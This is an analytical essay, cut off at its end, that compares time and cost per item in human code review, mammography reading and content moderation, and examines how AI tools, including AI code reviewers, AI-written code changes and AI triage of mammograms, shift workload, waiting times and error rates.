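The methods differ too much for the figures to show that reviewing time has doubled or tripled since 2016. People who estimate their own time may include interruptions, corridor discussions and time spent thinking away from the screen, which logs do not record. Newman and colleagues also invited only people who had commented in the company's development tools in the previous six weeks, so they probably missed developers who review very little. Reviewing time may still have risen, since AI tools now help developers produce more code.

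The project tracker's figures are less reliable than the others. They record how long tasks had the status "code review", and a task can keep that status while nobody is reviewing it. *Learning to Boost the Efficiency of Modern Code Review* treats this time as a share of developers' working time and compares it directly with Google's 3.2 hours, but some of it was probably spent waiting.

These surveys report hours but not the number of changes reviewed, so they don't give the minutes per change. Someone who spends 8 hours a week on review would take 2 hours per change if they reviewed 4 changes, but 48 minutes if they reviewed 10. *Does Code Review Speed Matter for Practitioners?* (Kudrjavets and Rastogi, 2023), a smaller survey of 75 practitioners, found that 54% did more than 10 reviews a month. This is compatible with Google's median of 4 a week, or about 17 a month.

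### Why waiting time can't replace reviewing time

Researchers have published far more data on elapsed time than on active review time. Public records show when an author submitted a change and when someone merged it, but not when anyone was reading it. Engineers also care more about elapsed time, and the practitioners in Kudrjavets and Rastogi's survey ranked time to merge as the most useful measure of review speed.

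At Google, the median review took just under 4 hours from start to finish, about 60 times the 4 minutes of active time that Egelman's team measured. At the other companies that Sadowski and colleagues compared with Google, median times to approval ranged from about 15 to 24 hours. These elapsed times don't show whether reviewers there spent longer working on each change.

Companies can cut the time a change waits for review without changing the work of reviewing it, so a researcher can't reliably estimate reviewing time from elapsed time. Meta built a tool that sends chat reminders to the people most likely to review a neglected change. The average time that changes spent in review fell by 7%, and the share that waited more than three days fell by 12%. The reminders presumably led people to start sooner, and there is no reason to think people read the changes any faster.

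Some of the elapsed time comes after reviewers have finished their work. *Mining Code Review Data to Understand Waiting Times Between Acceptance and Merging* covers half a million reviews in open-source projects. In projects that used the review tool Phabricator, someone had to merge each approved change by hand. Cutting the delay between approval and merging in those projects could have shortened the whole process by 29% to 63%.

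A short elapsed time may also mean that nobody reviewed the change properly. Meta's engineers knew of this risk when they set out to speed up reviews, so they tracked active review time as well. If reviewers had begun approving changes without reading them, both figures would have fallen, and a company tracking only elapsed time would have counted this as a success.

In data from *3100 Opinions on Code Review in an AI World* (2026), changes written by AI agents had a lower median time to merge than human changes in every month studied, but they were also less likely to get any review. The median for AI-written changes rose from about 20 minutes in May 2025 to 2 or 3 hours by early 2026, while the share merged without review fell. Part of that rise may have come from people reviewing more of them.

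### How many flaws reviewers find

*Less is More* (2022) describes an experiment in which about 150 developers reviewed code with two planted security vulnerabilities. Some received no special instructions. The other 117 were asked to focus on security, and some of them also got a checklist.

| | First vulnerability found | Second vulnerability found |
|---|---|---|
| No security instructions | 3% | 21% |
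| Security instructions | about 46% | about 62% |

The uninstructed group had only about 33 people, so the 3% is one person and the 21% is seven. Even so, the difference between the groups is much too large to be chance. One participant explained that they had looked at the code's structure and readability instead of its security. *Software Security during Modern Code Review* (2022) summarises an earlier experiment with a similar result. Developers often missed a well-known and easily detected vulnerability, but many of those who learned that the change contained one could find it.

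Many of these misses therefore came from what the reviewers were looking for, not from a lack of skill. Telling reviewers what to look for costs almost nothing and can lower the cost per flaw found. Suppose that 1 change in 100 contains a flaw like the second one and that each review costs $85. Uninstructed reviewers would find 21% of the flaws, at about $40,000 per flaw found, while instructed reviewers would find 62%, at about $14,000 each. These figures assume that instructed reviewers take no longer, and they include the entire cost of reviewing even though they count only one kind of flaw.

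Reviewers told to concentrate on security may overlook ordinary bugs, so a company that gave this instruction for every change might gain less than the experiment suggests. Even with the instruction, more than a third of reviewers missed the easier flaw and over half missed the harder one.

False alarms are harder to measure because reviewers can reasonably disagree about whether code is good enough. METR (2026), an organisation that tests AI systems, asked four maintainers, who decide what goes into an open-source project's code, to review 47 human-written changes that the projects had already accepted. The maintainers did not know who had written each change, and they accepted only 68%.

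If the original decisions were all correct, the maintainers wrongly rejected about 15 of the 47 changes. But rejection was more likely than usual because the maintainers could not run the usual automatic tests, and the code's authors could not answer questions or make corrections. Most rejections also seem to have concerned small things, since the maintainers rated around 85% of the changes as at least four-fifths of the way to acceptable. With only 47 changes, the true acceptance rate could easily be ten percentage points higher or lower.

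Researchers know less about what a second reviewer adds in code review than in breast screening. According to Sadowski and colleagues, Rigby and Bird compared several companies and open-source projects and concluded that two reviewers find an optimal number of defects. They based this on the number of comments, which barely rose when more than two people took part. At Google, by contrast, changes with more reviewers received more comments. Comment counts don't show how many defects a second reviewer finds that the first one missed, because a comment can be a question, a compliment or a request to rename something.

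### What reviewers comment on

Most review comments are not about bugs. Of the 44 engineers in the Google survey, only 2 said that reviewers had found a bug in their change. At that rate, with an average of 39 minutes of reviewing per change, finding one bug would take about 14 hours and cost nearly $1,900. Two cases are too few for a reliable rate, so the true share of changes in which reviewers find a bug could be anywhere from about 0.6% to 15%, and the cost per bug found from roughly $500 to $15,000.

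*Same Scrutiny, More Time* (Khojah, de Oliveira Neto and colleagues, 2026) cites a classification by Beller and colleagues in which about 15% of the changes programmers made after a code review affected what the program does. The rest made the code easier to read, document or maintain. The figure more often quoted from Beller's work is 25%, but by either figure, most of the changes had nothing to do with bugs.

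Only part of the cost of review should be attributed to finding bugs, because review has other benefits. Clearer code saves time for everyone who edits it later, and reviewers learn about parts of the program they didn't write. All 44 engineers in Google's survey considered code review valuable overall, including the 42 who did not report that it had found a bug in their latest change. None of these studies estimates the monetary value of those other benefits, so the cost per bug is an upper limit on what a company pays for finding bugs alone.

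The focus of code review may be shifting as AI tools take over some of the minor corrections. In the survey by Newman and colleagues, 71% of developers said their reviews now focused more on higher-level matters such as design and purpose, while 14% disagreed. But 62% said that reviewing felt less like mentoring than before, which suggests that one traditional benefit of review is shrinking. One interviewee complained of passing comments to a colleague's AI tool instead of teaching the colleague.

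### How long people take to review AI-written changes

None of the studies here reports how many minutes people spend reviewing a real AI-written change, but several provide partial evidence. Khojah and colleagues asked 32 software practitioners to review four Python files while a camera tracked their eyes. The files contained planted faults and averaged 77 lines, and participants had up to 10 minutes for each. People had written all of the code, but the researchers labelled some passages as the work of an invented AI tool. Some participants saw a passage with the label, and others saw the same passage without it.

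Participants looked at labelled passages for longer, by up to 60% when the code was more complex, but did not seem to read them more thoroughly. The researchers judged thoroughness by how far the eyes jumped between points, since short jumps suggest close reading, and the jumps were about as long with the label as without it. The researchers did not count how many of the faults participants found, so the extra time might still have helped.

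This experiment isolates the effect of believing that an AI wrote the code. Actual AI-written code may also differ in quality. *Who Pays the Review Cost?* (Rahman, Alam and colleagues, 2026) cites an analysis of 278,790 review conversations in which human reviewers needed 11.8% more rounds for AI-generated code than for human-written code.

If reviewing time rises in proportion to the number of rounds, the average would increase from 39 minutes to roughly 44, at a cost of about $94. If the 60% increase applied to the whole review, the average would be roughly 62 minutes, at a cost of about $135. The higher estimate is probably too high for most changes, because 60% was the largest effect in the experiment and applied only to the time spent looking at labelled passages.

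Some of the extra time may go into checking that a change solves the right problem. In the survey by Newman and colleagues, 56% of developers said they put more effort into this than before, while 15% disagreed. Nearly half said that authors were now more often unable to explain their own changes. When that happens, reviewers have to work out what the code is for, which the author used to explain in a sentence.

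*Plausible Is Not Enough* (2026) reports how 239 practitioners ranked eight reviewing activities by the time they took. Writing feedback ranked lower for AI-written changes than for human-written ones. This could mean that reviewers write less feedback or that other activities take longer. The ranking doesn't show whether total review time has gone up, because it only compares activities with each other.

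The figures above apply only to changes that people review. *These Aren't the Reviews You're Looking For* (2026) covers 33,596 pull requests written by AI agents. Of these, 61% had no recorded review and 23% had reviews only from other AI agents. People visibly took part in reviewing the remaining 16%. If those reviews took an average of 44 to 62 minutes, human review time would average 7 to 10 minutes across all the pull requests.

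That average could be too low, because a project owner may read a change carefully and merge it without commenting. It could also be too high, because some participants were instructing the agent instead of checking its code. Either way, a low average cost per AI-written change may mean that most changes went unchecked.

### How often people reject AI-written changes

Rejections raise the cost of each accepted change. The maintainers in METR's study also reviewed 296 AI-written changes, nearly all of which had passed automated tests. They accepted only about a third to a half of the passing changes. Maintainers reject some human-written changes too, but after METR adjusted for this, roughly half of the passing changes were still not good enough to merge. Some failed to solve the problem or broke other code, while others worked but were badly written.

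At these rates, a maintainer reviews two or three AI-written changes for each one accepted, compared with about one and a half human-written ones. The real difference is probably smaller, because a maintainer would normally ask for corrections instead of starting again with a new change. The AI models in the study are also more than a year old, and current ones would probably do better. METR asked the maintainers to record how long each review took, which could have given a direct comparison, but its article doesn't report the times.

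AI tools do better on simple tasks. *Automating Low-Risk Code Review at Meta* (Adams, Banga and colleagues, 2026) describes an AI tool that handles routine jobs such as deleting unused code and fixing broken tests. Meta was merging about 3,000 of the tool's changes a week, and 59% of them needed no human revisions. The maintainers in METR's study were judging fixes for reported problems in well-known projects, where an agent can make more kinds of mistakes.

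### The price of an automated review

AI systems can also review code. In March 2026 Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, released a tool that uses a team of AI agents to look for bugs in each pull request. A typical review costs $15 to $25 and takes about 20 minutes, according to TechRadar's *Anthropic launches a new code review tool to check AI-generated content*.

At $130 an hour, the price of an automated review would pay for 7 to 12 minutes of an engineer's time. The automated review costs about twice as much as the median human review, but a fifth to a third as much as the average one, which costs $85. The gap was much wider in moderation, where the AI model that Levi and colleagues tested cost about a seventeenth as much as the human reviewers.

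The total cost also depends on how often the tool runs. According to Anthropic's *Code Review* documentation, customers can have the tool review a change every time the author uploads a new version, which costs the most, or only when someone asks. Two reviews of the same change at the typical price would cost $30 to $50.

An AI review tool saves a company money only if it replaces human reading, and it may add to that reading. Newman and colleagues surveyed developers and found that, of those who had seen AI-generated comments on changes they were reviewing, 89% had checked whether the comments were valid and 56% had dismissed or flagged unhelpful ones. Every five minutes spent handling these comments adds nearly $11 to the cost of the change. *From Code Review to Code Critique* (2026), which describes work at Meta, reports that existing AI reviewers commented too much on style and too little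 on correctness and security, the problems that human reviewers consistently acted on.

An automated review might still be worth buying if it finds bugs that people miss. Anthropic's *Bringing Code Review to Claude Code* (2026) reports that customers told the company many changes got a quick skim instead of a close reading. This is plausible, since a tenth of Google's reviews took 14 seconds or less. For a change like that, a $20 automated review would add a lot to the cost, but a human review that used 50 cents' worth of time was unlikely to find much.

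Meta has removed the human reviewer from some low-risk changes. When Adams and her colleagues reported on its system, it had reviewed 535,290 changes, of which 331,720 had been merged.

The company later reversed these changes a third as often as others, and they caused serious incidents a fiftieth as often. The AI system was designed to handle only the changes least likely to cause trouble, so these lower rates aren't evidence that it reviews better than people do.

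Adams and colleagues also report that the system cut the median time changes spent waiting for and undergoing review by 35%, and the median time to close a change by "over 330%". A reduction can't exceed 100%, so the second figure presumably means that human-reviewed changes took several times as long to close. Both figures measure elapsed time, so we can't tell from them how many hours of reviewing Meta saved. If low-risk changes are mostly ones that people approve in a few minutes, the saving could be small. At Google, on the lower lognormal estimate, automating the quickest half of all reviews would have freed only about 3% of reviewers' time.

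## How review time grows with difficulty

Average times per item mix quick cases with slow ones, so they understate how long people take per item once software handles the easy cases and leaves them the harder ones. Mammography has the best data on how much longer harder cases take, because logs record each reading and later diagnoses show which women had cancer.

### Normal and suspicious mammograms

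*Nationwide real-world implementation of AI for cancer detection in population-based mammography screening* (Eisemann, Bunk and colleagues, 2025) describes PRAIM, a study of 461,818 women in Germany's screening programme. AI software scored every mammogram and tagged more than half as normal before anyone read them. If a radiologist judged one of the most suspicious mammograms to be normal, the software displayed a warning and marked the area to look at again. It left the mammograms between these two groups unclassified.

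Radiologists spent a median of 16 seconds on mammograms tagged normal, 30 seconds on unclassified ones and 99 seconds on those with a warning. The 99 seconds include both a first reading and a second look, so they overstate the time needed for a single reading of a hard case.

*Discordant and false-negative interpretations at digital breast tomosynthesis* (Skaane, Østerås and colleagues, 2023) reports reading times from a trial in Oslo. Tomosynthesis combines X-rays taken from several angles into a stack of thin slices. Four radiologists separately read each of 24,301 women's examinations, each using a different set of images. The healthy women in the table are those whom all four radiologists cleared and who had no cancer diagnosed within two years.

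| Median seconds per reading | Healthy women | Cancers missed | Cancers found |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary mammogram | 25 | 32 | 88 |
| Ordinary mammogram with older detection software | 28 | 48 | 106 |
| Tomosynthesis with ordinary mammogram | 62 | 76 | 151 |
| Tomosynthesis with synthetic mammogram | 58 | 78 | 146 |

On ordinary mammograms, readers took at least three and a half times as long when they found a cancer as when the woman was healthy. With tomosynthesis, the ratio was lower, at about two and a half, because viewing the slices at least doubled the reading time for healthy women. Some of the extra time on cancers probably went on paperwork, since readers had to describe anything they flagged.

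Cancer cases add little to total reading time. One reader of ordinary mammograms found about 6 cancers per 1,000 women, and reading those cases at 88 seconds each took only about 2% of the total. Suspicious images from healthy women are far more common. Nearly 16% of the women got a suspicious score from at least one of the four readers, but screening found cancer in fewer than 1%.

Reading time also depended heavily on the radiologist. For ordinary mammograms of healthy women, the fastest radiologist's median was 14 seconds and the slowest radiologist's was 48 seconds, a gap about as wide as the one between reading times for healthy women and for women with cancer.

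In *Interpretation time for screening mammography* (2020), Schwartz, Hillis and colleagues worked out which features of a case add time, using 1,832 mammograms that ten American radiologists had read at weekends, when fewer people interrupt. Each additional image added 8.7% to reading time, and each mark from older detection software added 4.35%. A mammogram that led to a recall took about 48% longer than a completely normal one.

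Schwartz and colleagues detected no effect of breast density on reading time after allowing for these other features. Dense tissue can hide a cancer, so this kind of difficulty may raise the miss rate without slowing the reader.

### How AI tags change reading speed

Some of the gap between 16 and 30 seconds in PRAIM may come from the "normal" tag. Radiologists who see the tag may look less carefully, and the software also offered a list of only these cases for quick reading one after another. PRAIM can't separate these effects from real differences in difficulty, because it could time only readings done with the AI software.

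Goh, Du and colleagues (*Impact of AI on Breast Cancer Detection Rates in Mammography*, 2025) timed the same radiologists in Singapore with and without AI. With AI, the four consultants' mean time fell from 73 to 58 seconds for women without cancer, but only from 88 to 83 seconds for women with cancer. AI widened the gap between easy and hard cases from 15 seconds to about 25. The radiologists always used AI in the second round, so practice may account for part of the speed-up. Half the women had cancer, far more than in screening.

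### What remains after software takes the easy cases

AI tagged 56.7% of the PRAIM mammograms as normal. Their mean reading time was 39 seconds, against 67 seconds for all the others. The average over every mammogram was therefore:

0.567 × 39 + 0.433 × 67 = 22 + 29 = 51 seconds

If radiologists stopped reading the normal mammograms, the number of readings would fall by 57%, but total reading time would fall by only 43%, from 51 seconds per original mammogram to 29. The average time per reading would rise by 31%, from 51 seconds to 67, even though no mammogram had become harder to read.

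Eisemann and colleagues describe this scenario as a 56.7% reduction in workload because they count readings instead of minutes. Their timings come from the group that used AI, where the share tagged normal was slightly higher, at 59.4%. At that share, 54% of the reading time would remain. At the 56.7% share, using the medians of 16 and 30 seconds instead of the means leaves 59% of the time, so the result doesn't depend much on a few very long readings.

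The time saved by dropping the normal cases depends on the starting point. If AI sped up German radiologists as much as it did the consultants in Singapore, they would have averaged about 59 seconds per mammogram without it. Dropping the normal cases would save about half of that time, though some of the saving would come from the tags, which make people read faster even if they still read every case.

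Mammograms that AI does not tag as normal cost more to read, but they contain nearly all the cancers. In the AI group, radiologists found 20 cancers among the 154,891 mammograms tagged normal and 1,659 among the other 105,848. Assuming two readings per woman at the mean times, they spent about 168 hours per cancer found in the normal group and 2.4 hours in the rest. At the Swedish rate of €79 an hour, finding a cancer costs about €13,000 in the normal group and €190 in the rest. Radiologists also recalled 1,905 women whose mammograms AI had tagged normal, or about 95 for each cancer found.

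Cost estimates that use one price for every reading do not account for the selection effect. Hovda and colleagues warned that if AI decides which cases need only one reader, the time saved is hard to predict, because the high-risk cases that still need two are probably slower to read. For example, the Swedish cost model described earlier values the readings that AI makes unnecessary at €20,703 per 1,000 women. If those readings were faster than average by the same proportion as the normal ones in PRAIM, they would be worth about €15,800, though the AI option would still be cheaper overall.

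The effect is much stronger in code review, where times vary more. On the lower lognormal estimate for Google, automating the quickest half of reviews would hardly reduce the total time, but it would raise the average time per human review from 26 minutes to about 50, and the average cost from $57 to about $110. A manager who saw only the new average time might conclude that reviewers had become slower.

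### Reading time and missed findings

If people missed cancers mainly because they rushed, the missed ones should have taken less time than healthy women's images. In Oslo they took longer with every set of images, though far less time than cancers that readers found. (The article's text sets 48 seconds against 32 as if the second figure were for healthy women, but its table of individual readers lists both as times for missed cancers.)

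Skaane and colleagues looked at cancers that one reader caught and another missed, and found that some of the misses were fast. Among cancers detectable with both techniques, readers spent less time than on a typical healthy woman's images in 20% of the misses on ordinary mammograms and 27% of those on tomosynthesis. The share was 46% for spiky or distorted cancers that only tomosynthesis revealed. Readers who found these cancers spent a median of more than 200 seconds on the images, while those who missed them spent about 60 to 70.

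Skaane and colleagues suggest that readers who miss a cancer quickly never noticed it, while those who miss it after a longer look noticed something but decided it was harmless. Looking longer could prevent the fast misses, but preventing the slower ones would take better judgement or a second opinion.

In some data, longer readings are even associated with more mistakes. Ivanovic, Broadhead and colleagues (2023), in *Factors Associated With Neuroradiologic Diagnostic Errors*, compared 564 brain and spine scans that had a diagnostic error with 1,019 that didn't, matching the two groups by radiologist and type of scan. The scans with errors took a mean of 16.3 minutes to interpret, and the others took 14.8. After adjustment for workload, weekend work and other factors, longer interpretation was associated with higher odds of an error (odds ratio 1.18). That ratio is presumably for an increase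 of something like one standard deviation, about 17 minutes, because an 18% rise in the odds for every minute would have made the difference between the two means much larger.

Hard scans take longer to read and also cause more errors, so a link between reading time and errors doesn't mean that radiologists would make fewer mistakes if they hurried. Suppose easy scans take 10 minutes and have a 2% error rate, while hard scans take 20 minutes and have a 10% error rate. If spending 5 more minutes on each hard scan halved the error rate to 5%, hard scans would still have more errors than easy ones. A comparison across all the scans would then link slower reading with more errors, even though the extra time prevented errors in this example.

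Matching by type of scan removes only part of this problem, since one brain MRI can be much harder than another. Interruptions may also contribute, because Ivanovic and colleagues measured the time since the radiologist's previous report. A phone call in the middle of a scan would lengthen that time and might also cause a mistake. The link between interpretation time and mistakes appeared only after adjustment, and not at weekends, so it isn't very robust.

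One way to separate effort from difficulty is to compare how long different people spend on cases they consider normal. In *Computed tomographic colonography*, Obaro, Plumb and colleagues (2019) made this comparison for seven radiologists who read 5,191 CT scans of the bowel at two British hospitals. Radiologists have no polyps to measure on a scan they report as clear, so their reading time mostly reflects how thoroughly they searched.

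Radiologists who spent 16% longer than their colleagues on clear scans had a 1% higher polyp detection rate. If that means one percentage point, as seems likely, finding one more patient with a polyp takes about 8 extra hours of reading and costs around €640 at the Swedish rate. There were only seven radiologists, so other differences between them could explain the result. However, the faster hospital spent half as long on clear scans as the slower one and found polyps in more of its patients (12.2% against 9.5%), possibly because its patients had more polyps.

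Results for individual readers in Oslo were also mixed. On ordinary mammograms, the two slowest readers found 19 of 20 (95%) and 28 of 35 (80%) of the cancers in the cases they read. The other six found between 54% and 67%, and their rates had no obvious relation to their speed.

Extra time seems to help most when something directs it to the right case. PRAIM's software displayed a warning on 2,233 examinations that a radiologist had just passed, and the second look led to 204 cancer diagnoses. If each second look took 69 seconds, the difference between the median times for warned and unclassified cases, finding one of these cancers took about 13 minutes. At 5 minutes per warning, it would have taken just under an hour. The second readers in the Netherlands needed about 14 hours per added cancer. This comparison somewhat overstates the software's advantage, because the other radiologist might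 have caught some of the 204 anyway.

### Inspection speed in code review

Studies of code review usually measure speed in lines per hour. *Recommended Practices for Spreadsheet Testing* (2007) gives figures from two older studies of formal inspections, by Basili and Perricone and by Russell. The last column of the table shows errors found per hour, calculated by multiplying the errors found per line by the speed.

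| Study | Lines per hour | Errors found per 1,000 lines | Errors found per hour |
|---|---|---|---|
| Basili and Perricone | 50 | 16 | 0.8 |
| Basili and Perricone | 150 | 12 | 1.8 |
| Basili and Perricone | 200 | 6 | 1.2 |
| Russell | 150 | 37 | 5.6 |
| Russell | 450 | 15 | 6.8 |
| Russell | 750 | 8 | 6.0 |

Slower inspectors found far more of the errors in a given piece of code. In Russell's data, though, inspectors found about six errors per hour at any speed. If that pattern is general, rushing leaves more errors in the code without reducing the time it takes to find each one.

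Slow inspections may find more errors partly because errors slow an inspection down. An inspector has to stop and record each one, and this alone would make slow inspections look more productive.

*The Cost and Benefits of Static Analysis During Development* (Nichols, 2020) reports more recent industrial data from an organisation that wrote avionics software. Developers checked their own code at 709 lines an hour and found 14% of the defects present. Their colleagues then inspected it at 214 lines an hour and found 68% of the remaining defects. The slower pace can't explain all of the difference, because the developers were looking for their own mistakes, while their colleagues were reading code they hadn't written.

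A business software organisation in the same study inspected code more slowly, at 64 lines an hour, but found about the same share of defects, 65%. At $130 an hour, inspecting 1,000 lines would cost about $610 at the avionics pace and $2,020 at the slower one. The slower team may have had harder code. It may also have reached the point where more time finds few extra defects.

A widely repeated rule limits code review to around 400 lines an hour. According to a summary on the blog mikeconley.ca, reviewers slower than that found more defects than average, while those faster than 450 lines an hour found fewer defects per line than average in 87% of cases. At Google, the median change is 24 lines and the median review takes 4 minutes, which implies about 360 lines an hour, just under the limit. This is only a rough check because the two medians come from different studies.

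### The size of a code change

Larger changes seem to get less thorough review. Kudrjavets and Rastogi cite a study by Baum and colleagues that found reviews were more effective on smaller changes. They also quote Google's guidance that 100 lines is a reasonable size and 1,000 is usually too large. AgileConnection's *The Largest Case Study of Code Reviews—Ever* reports that reviewers found far fewer defects per line once a review covered more than 200 lines.

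Defects found per line can be a misleading measure of how thoroughly changes of different lengths are reviewed. If a reviewer made two useful comments on every change, a 20-line change would score ten times higher than a 200-line one. If both changes had the same density of defects, the reviewer would be missing more in the longer one, but large changes often include renamed files and other routine edits that contain few defects.

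*Does Order Matter?* (Rahman, Codabux and Roy, 2026) examined 330,343 changes that each touched at least two files. Each additional file reduced the odds that a given file would receive any comment by 8.7%, so the odds in a ten-file change are roughly half those in a two-file change. The paper also cites an experiment by Fregnan and colleagues, in which 106 participants were 64% more likely to find a bug in the first file than in the last and spent less time on the later files. The experiment is better evidence that reviewers' attention declines, because the experimenters controlled where the bugs were.

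Rahman, Codabux and Roy also looked for bugs that reviewers had missed. Their measure was very loose. They counted a file as having a missed bug if the next change to it was a bug fix, even if the bug was years old or unrelated to the earlier change. By this standard, 57% of all the files had a missed bug. The rate was above 60% for files in changes of two or three files, 35% at ten files and above 59% in changes of 20 or more. Because the measure is so loose, the low rate at ten files is only weak evidence that ten is the ideal size.

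None of these studies shows how many minutes of review an extra line adds. In *Do Small Code Changes Merge Faster?*, Kudrjavets, Nagappan and Rastogi (2022) compared the size of about 826,000 changes with the time until they were merged, not the minutes spent reviewing them. The data showed a weak link between size and time to merge, although they concluded that the two were unrelated. The rank correlation was 0.26, on a scale where 0 means no relation and 1 means that larger changes always take longer.

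Time to merge is elapsed time, including waiting, and its median in these data is about 17 hours. If a small change takes 4 minutes to review and a large one takes 40, the extra 36 minutes are under 4% of that median, and ordinary variation in waiting would hide them.

### Difficult posts in moderation

Most published moderation figures come from quotas and interviews, which don't separate clear posts from those that depend on context, or posts in a familiar language from posts in a language the moderator reads poorly. FanBase's figures of two seconds for gore and an hour or two for election misinformation aren't comparable, because the longer time was for a team discussion about how to handle a whole category of posts.

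A video's length sets a minimum review time unless moderators skip ahead. A moderator may have to watch for 30 seconds before reaching the part that breaks a rule, even if the violation is obvious. A long harmless video can therefore cost more to check than a short ambiguous one.

Quotas also limit how far review time can rise with difficulty. A moderator with 50 seconds per item can't spend five minutes working out whether a phrase is a slur or a joke. When items get harder, the recorded cost per decision stays the same, but moderators make more mistakes, or complicated posts pile up because nobody wants to open them, as Chatterjee saw when watching moderators in India.

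The selection effect is therefore risky for moderators. Suppose 80% of posts take 10 seconds and the rest take 60, for an average of 20. If software takes over the easy 80%, total review time falls by 40%, but the average for the remaining posts triples to 60 seconds. A contractor that kept the old quota of 180 posts an hour would demand three times the pace the work allows. Paying a fixed price per post would cause the same problem.

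### Which cost curves fit the data

Mammography and code review both need more than one figure for review time per item. For mammography, two figures are a reasonable approximation, such as 39 seconds for a case that AI tags normal and 67 seconds for any other. Total reading time then rises linearly with the number of harder cases.

Review time may also rise along a smooth curve. In Schwartz and colleagues' model, each extra computer mark multiplies a mammogram's reading time by 1.0435, so the increases compound. Four marks add 19%, compared with 17% if the increase were linear, a difference too small for any study of this size to detect. Seventeen marks would add 106%, compared with 74%, but only one mammogram had that many.

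A model of code review time needs a long tail, because the slowest tenth of Google's reviews took at least 200 times as long as the quickest tenth. Line counts alone are a poor guide to which changes will be slow to review. An estimate based on the median cost will understate the total, and the gap will grow once software handles the quick reviews.

The share of faults found probably rises with review time and then levels off. Russell's inspections and the two organisations in Nichols's study fit this pattern, but reviewers in those studies weren't randomly assigned a speed. The data therefore can't show when the gains level off, or how many more faults a particular reviewer would find in another ten minutes on the same item.

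## What happens to cost and errors as volume grows

An organisation with more items to review can hire more reviewers, give each reviewer more items, or let the items wait. Hiring keeps the cost per item roughly constant, so the total cost grows in proportion to volume. The other two options hold the wage bill down, but reviewers given more items may make more mistakes, and letting items wait may delay decisions.

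Of the three fields, breast screening comes closest to handling growth by hiring alone, because the programme's rules fix the number of readings per mammogram. If Norway screened twice as many women and two radiologists still read every mammogram, reading would take 13 person-years instead of 6.5. Cost rises in proportion to volume only while more radiologists are available at the same price, and each takes years to train. Until new radiologists arrive, the current ones have to read more mammograms or some mammograms have to wait.

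### How waiting time grows

In the simplest queueing model, one reviewer takes items in the order they arrive. Items arrive at random, and most take less than the average time to review while a few take much longer. The average time from arrival to decision is then:

**W = 1/(μ − λ)**

Here μ is the number of items the reviewer can finish in an hour (the service rate) and λ is the number that arrive in an hour. If λ reaches μ, the queue grows without limit.

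In this example, a reviewer averages 6 minutes per item, so can finish 10 an hour, and costs $60 an hour whether busy or idle.

| Share of capacity used | Arrivals per hour | Average time to decision | Wage cost per item |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 5 | 12 minutes | $12.00 |
| 80% | 8 | 30 minutes | $7.50 |
| 95% | 9.5 | 2 hours | $6.32 |
| 99% | 9.9 | 10 hours | $6.06 |

Raising the workload from 80% to 95% of capacity increases the number of items by 19% and quadruples the delay, though each review still takes 6 minutes. The cost per item falls, so a manager who watched only that figure would keep adding work.

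Larger teams can run closer to capacity. If two such reviewers share one queue and 16 items arrive an hour, each is still busy 80% of the time, but the average time to decision drops from 30 minutes to 17. Doubling both staff and volume therefore shortens the wait without changing the cost per item.

The wait also depends on how much review times vary. Bartolucci and Vivo (2026), in *Queue & AI*, use a standard formula in which the average wait before review starts is the product of three things:

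**wait = ρ/(1 − ρ) × (1 + c²)/2 × mean review time**

Here ρ is the share of capacity in use and c is the standard deviation of review times divided by their mean. The first factor is 4 at 80% of capacity and 19 at 95%. The second factor is 1 in the simple model. If review times are lognormal, it is about 1.3 for Norway's mammogram readings and about 21 for Google's code reviews on the lower estimate used earlier. The Google figure is so much higher because a few very long reviews delay everything queued behind them.

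With a mean of 26 minutes and reviewers at 80% of capacity, the formula gives an average wait of about 37 hours for a code change. Google's median review took under 4 hours from start to finish. This is partly because a median will be shorter than a mean here, but engineers also have more flexibility than the reviewer in the model. They can approve a one-line change before opening a long one, and since reviewing took only about 8% of their week, they could put other work aside when reviews piled up. Some of the cost of a busy week is then the programming that didn't get done.

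Bartolucci and Vivo also work out how carefully a reviewer should check when the queue is long. A minute spent on one item delays every item behind it, so the total delay grows with the number of items waiting. In their model, the best response is to let more low-risk items through unchecked and spend less time on the rest. Careless reviewing can still make a queue longer if the mistakes come back as work. For example, if every item has a fault and each missed fault takes an hour to repair, a 6-minute check that misses 5% of faults takes an average of 9 minutes per item including repairs, while a 4-minute check that misses 10% takes 10.

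### Errors on busy neuroradiology shifts

The best-known evidence on load per reviewer comes from *Shift Volume Directly Impacts Neuroradiology Error Rate* (Ivanovic, Broadhead and colleagues, 2024), which covers 16 neuroradiologists at an American university hospital. The hospital's quality records for 2014 to 2020 showed 643 errors, or 2.36 per 1,000 CT and MRI studies. The paper groups shifts by size in several ways, two of which are in the table.

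| Studies read per shift | Recorded errors per 1,000 studies |
|---|---|
| **Three groups** | |
| 19 or fewer | 1.34 |
| 20–28 | 1.88 |
| 29 or more | 2.60 |
| **Four groups** | |
| 24 or fewer | 1.59 |
| 25–66 | 2.44 |
| 67–90 | 3.03 |
| 91 or more | 2.07 |

The error rate on shifts of 67 to 90 studies was 2.26 times the rate on shifts of 19 or fewer, which is 126% higher, not "226% higher" as the abstract states. The article also suggests that limiting shifts to 19 studies could cut errors by 57%. The cut would be 43%, because the lowest rate is 57% of the overall rate.

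These two rates also come from different groupings. Within the four-group split, shifts with 67 to 90 studies had 1.9 times the error rate of shifts with the fewest studies. Even that ratio may be a little high, because Ivanovic and colleagues searched for the cut-offs that gave the strongest statistical result. They attribute the lower error rate in shifts with more than 90 studies to the small number of such shifts.

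The analysis did not adjust for anything else. Shifts ran from 6 to 12 hours, so a large total can mean a fast pace, a long day or both. Busy shifts may also have had a larger share of simple scans, such as normal head CTs. If so, the true effect of volume would be larger than the table suggests. In earlier work on the same records, shift volume was the main influence on errors, while experience, trainee involvement and emergency work had no detectable effect.

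A radiologist who reads 67 to 90 imaging studies in a nine-hour shift has 6 to 8 minutes for each. In the same group's earlier research, scans without errors took a mean of 14.8 minutes, a pace that would allow only 36 per shift. Radiologists on the busiest shifts must have had scans that were quicker to read, had more drafts from trainees, or spent less time looking at each scan.

Ivanovic and colleagues recommend limiting shifts to 19 to 26 studies, or about two to three an hour over nine hours. National guidelines allow more. Britain's Royal College of Radiologists allows up to six CT or MRI studies an hour, only two of them complex, and its Japanese counterpart allows four.

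A low limit on studies per shift would be expensive. Reading 1,000 studies takes about 13 shifts at 78 studies per shift and 53 shifts at 19. The 40 extra shifts would avoid 1.7 recorded errors, if volume causes the whole difference in error rates. At the Swedish rate of €79 an hour, that is about €17,000 per recorded error avoided. But the records include only a fraction of the real errors. Published rates of major errors in radiology run from 2% to 6%, roughly 8 to 25 times the recorded rate. If the unrecorded errors fell in the same proportion, avoiding one error would cost roughly €700 to €2,000.

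### Long sessions in breast screening

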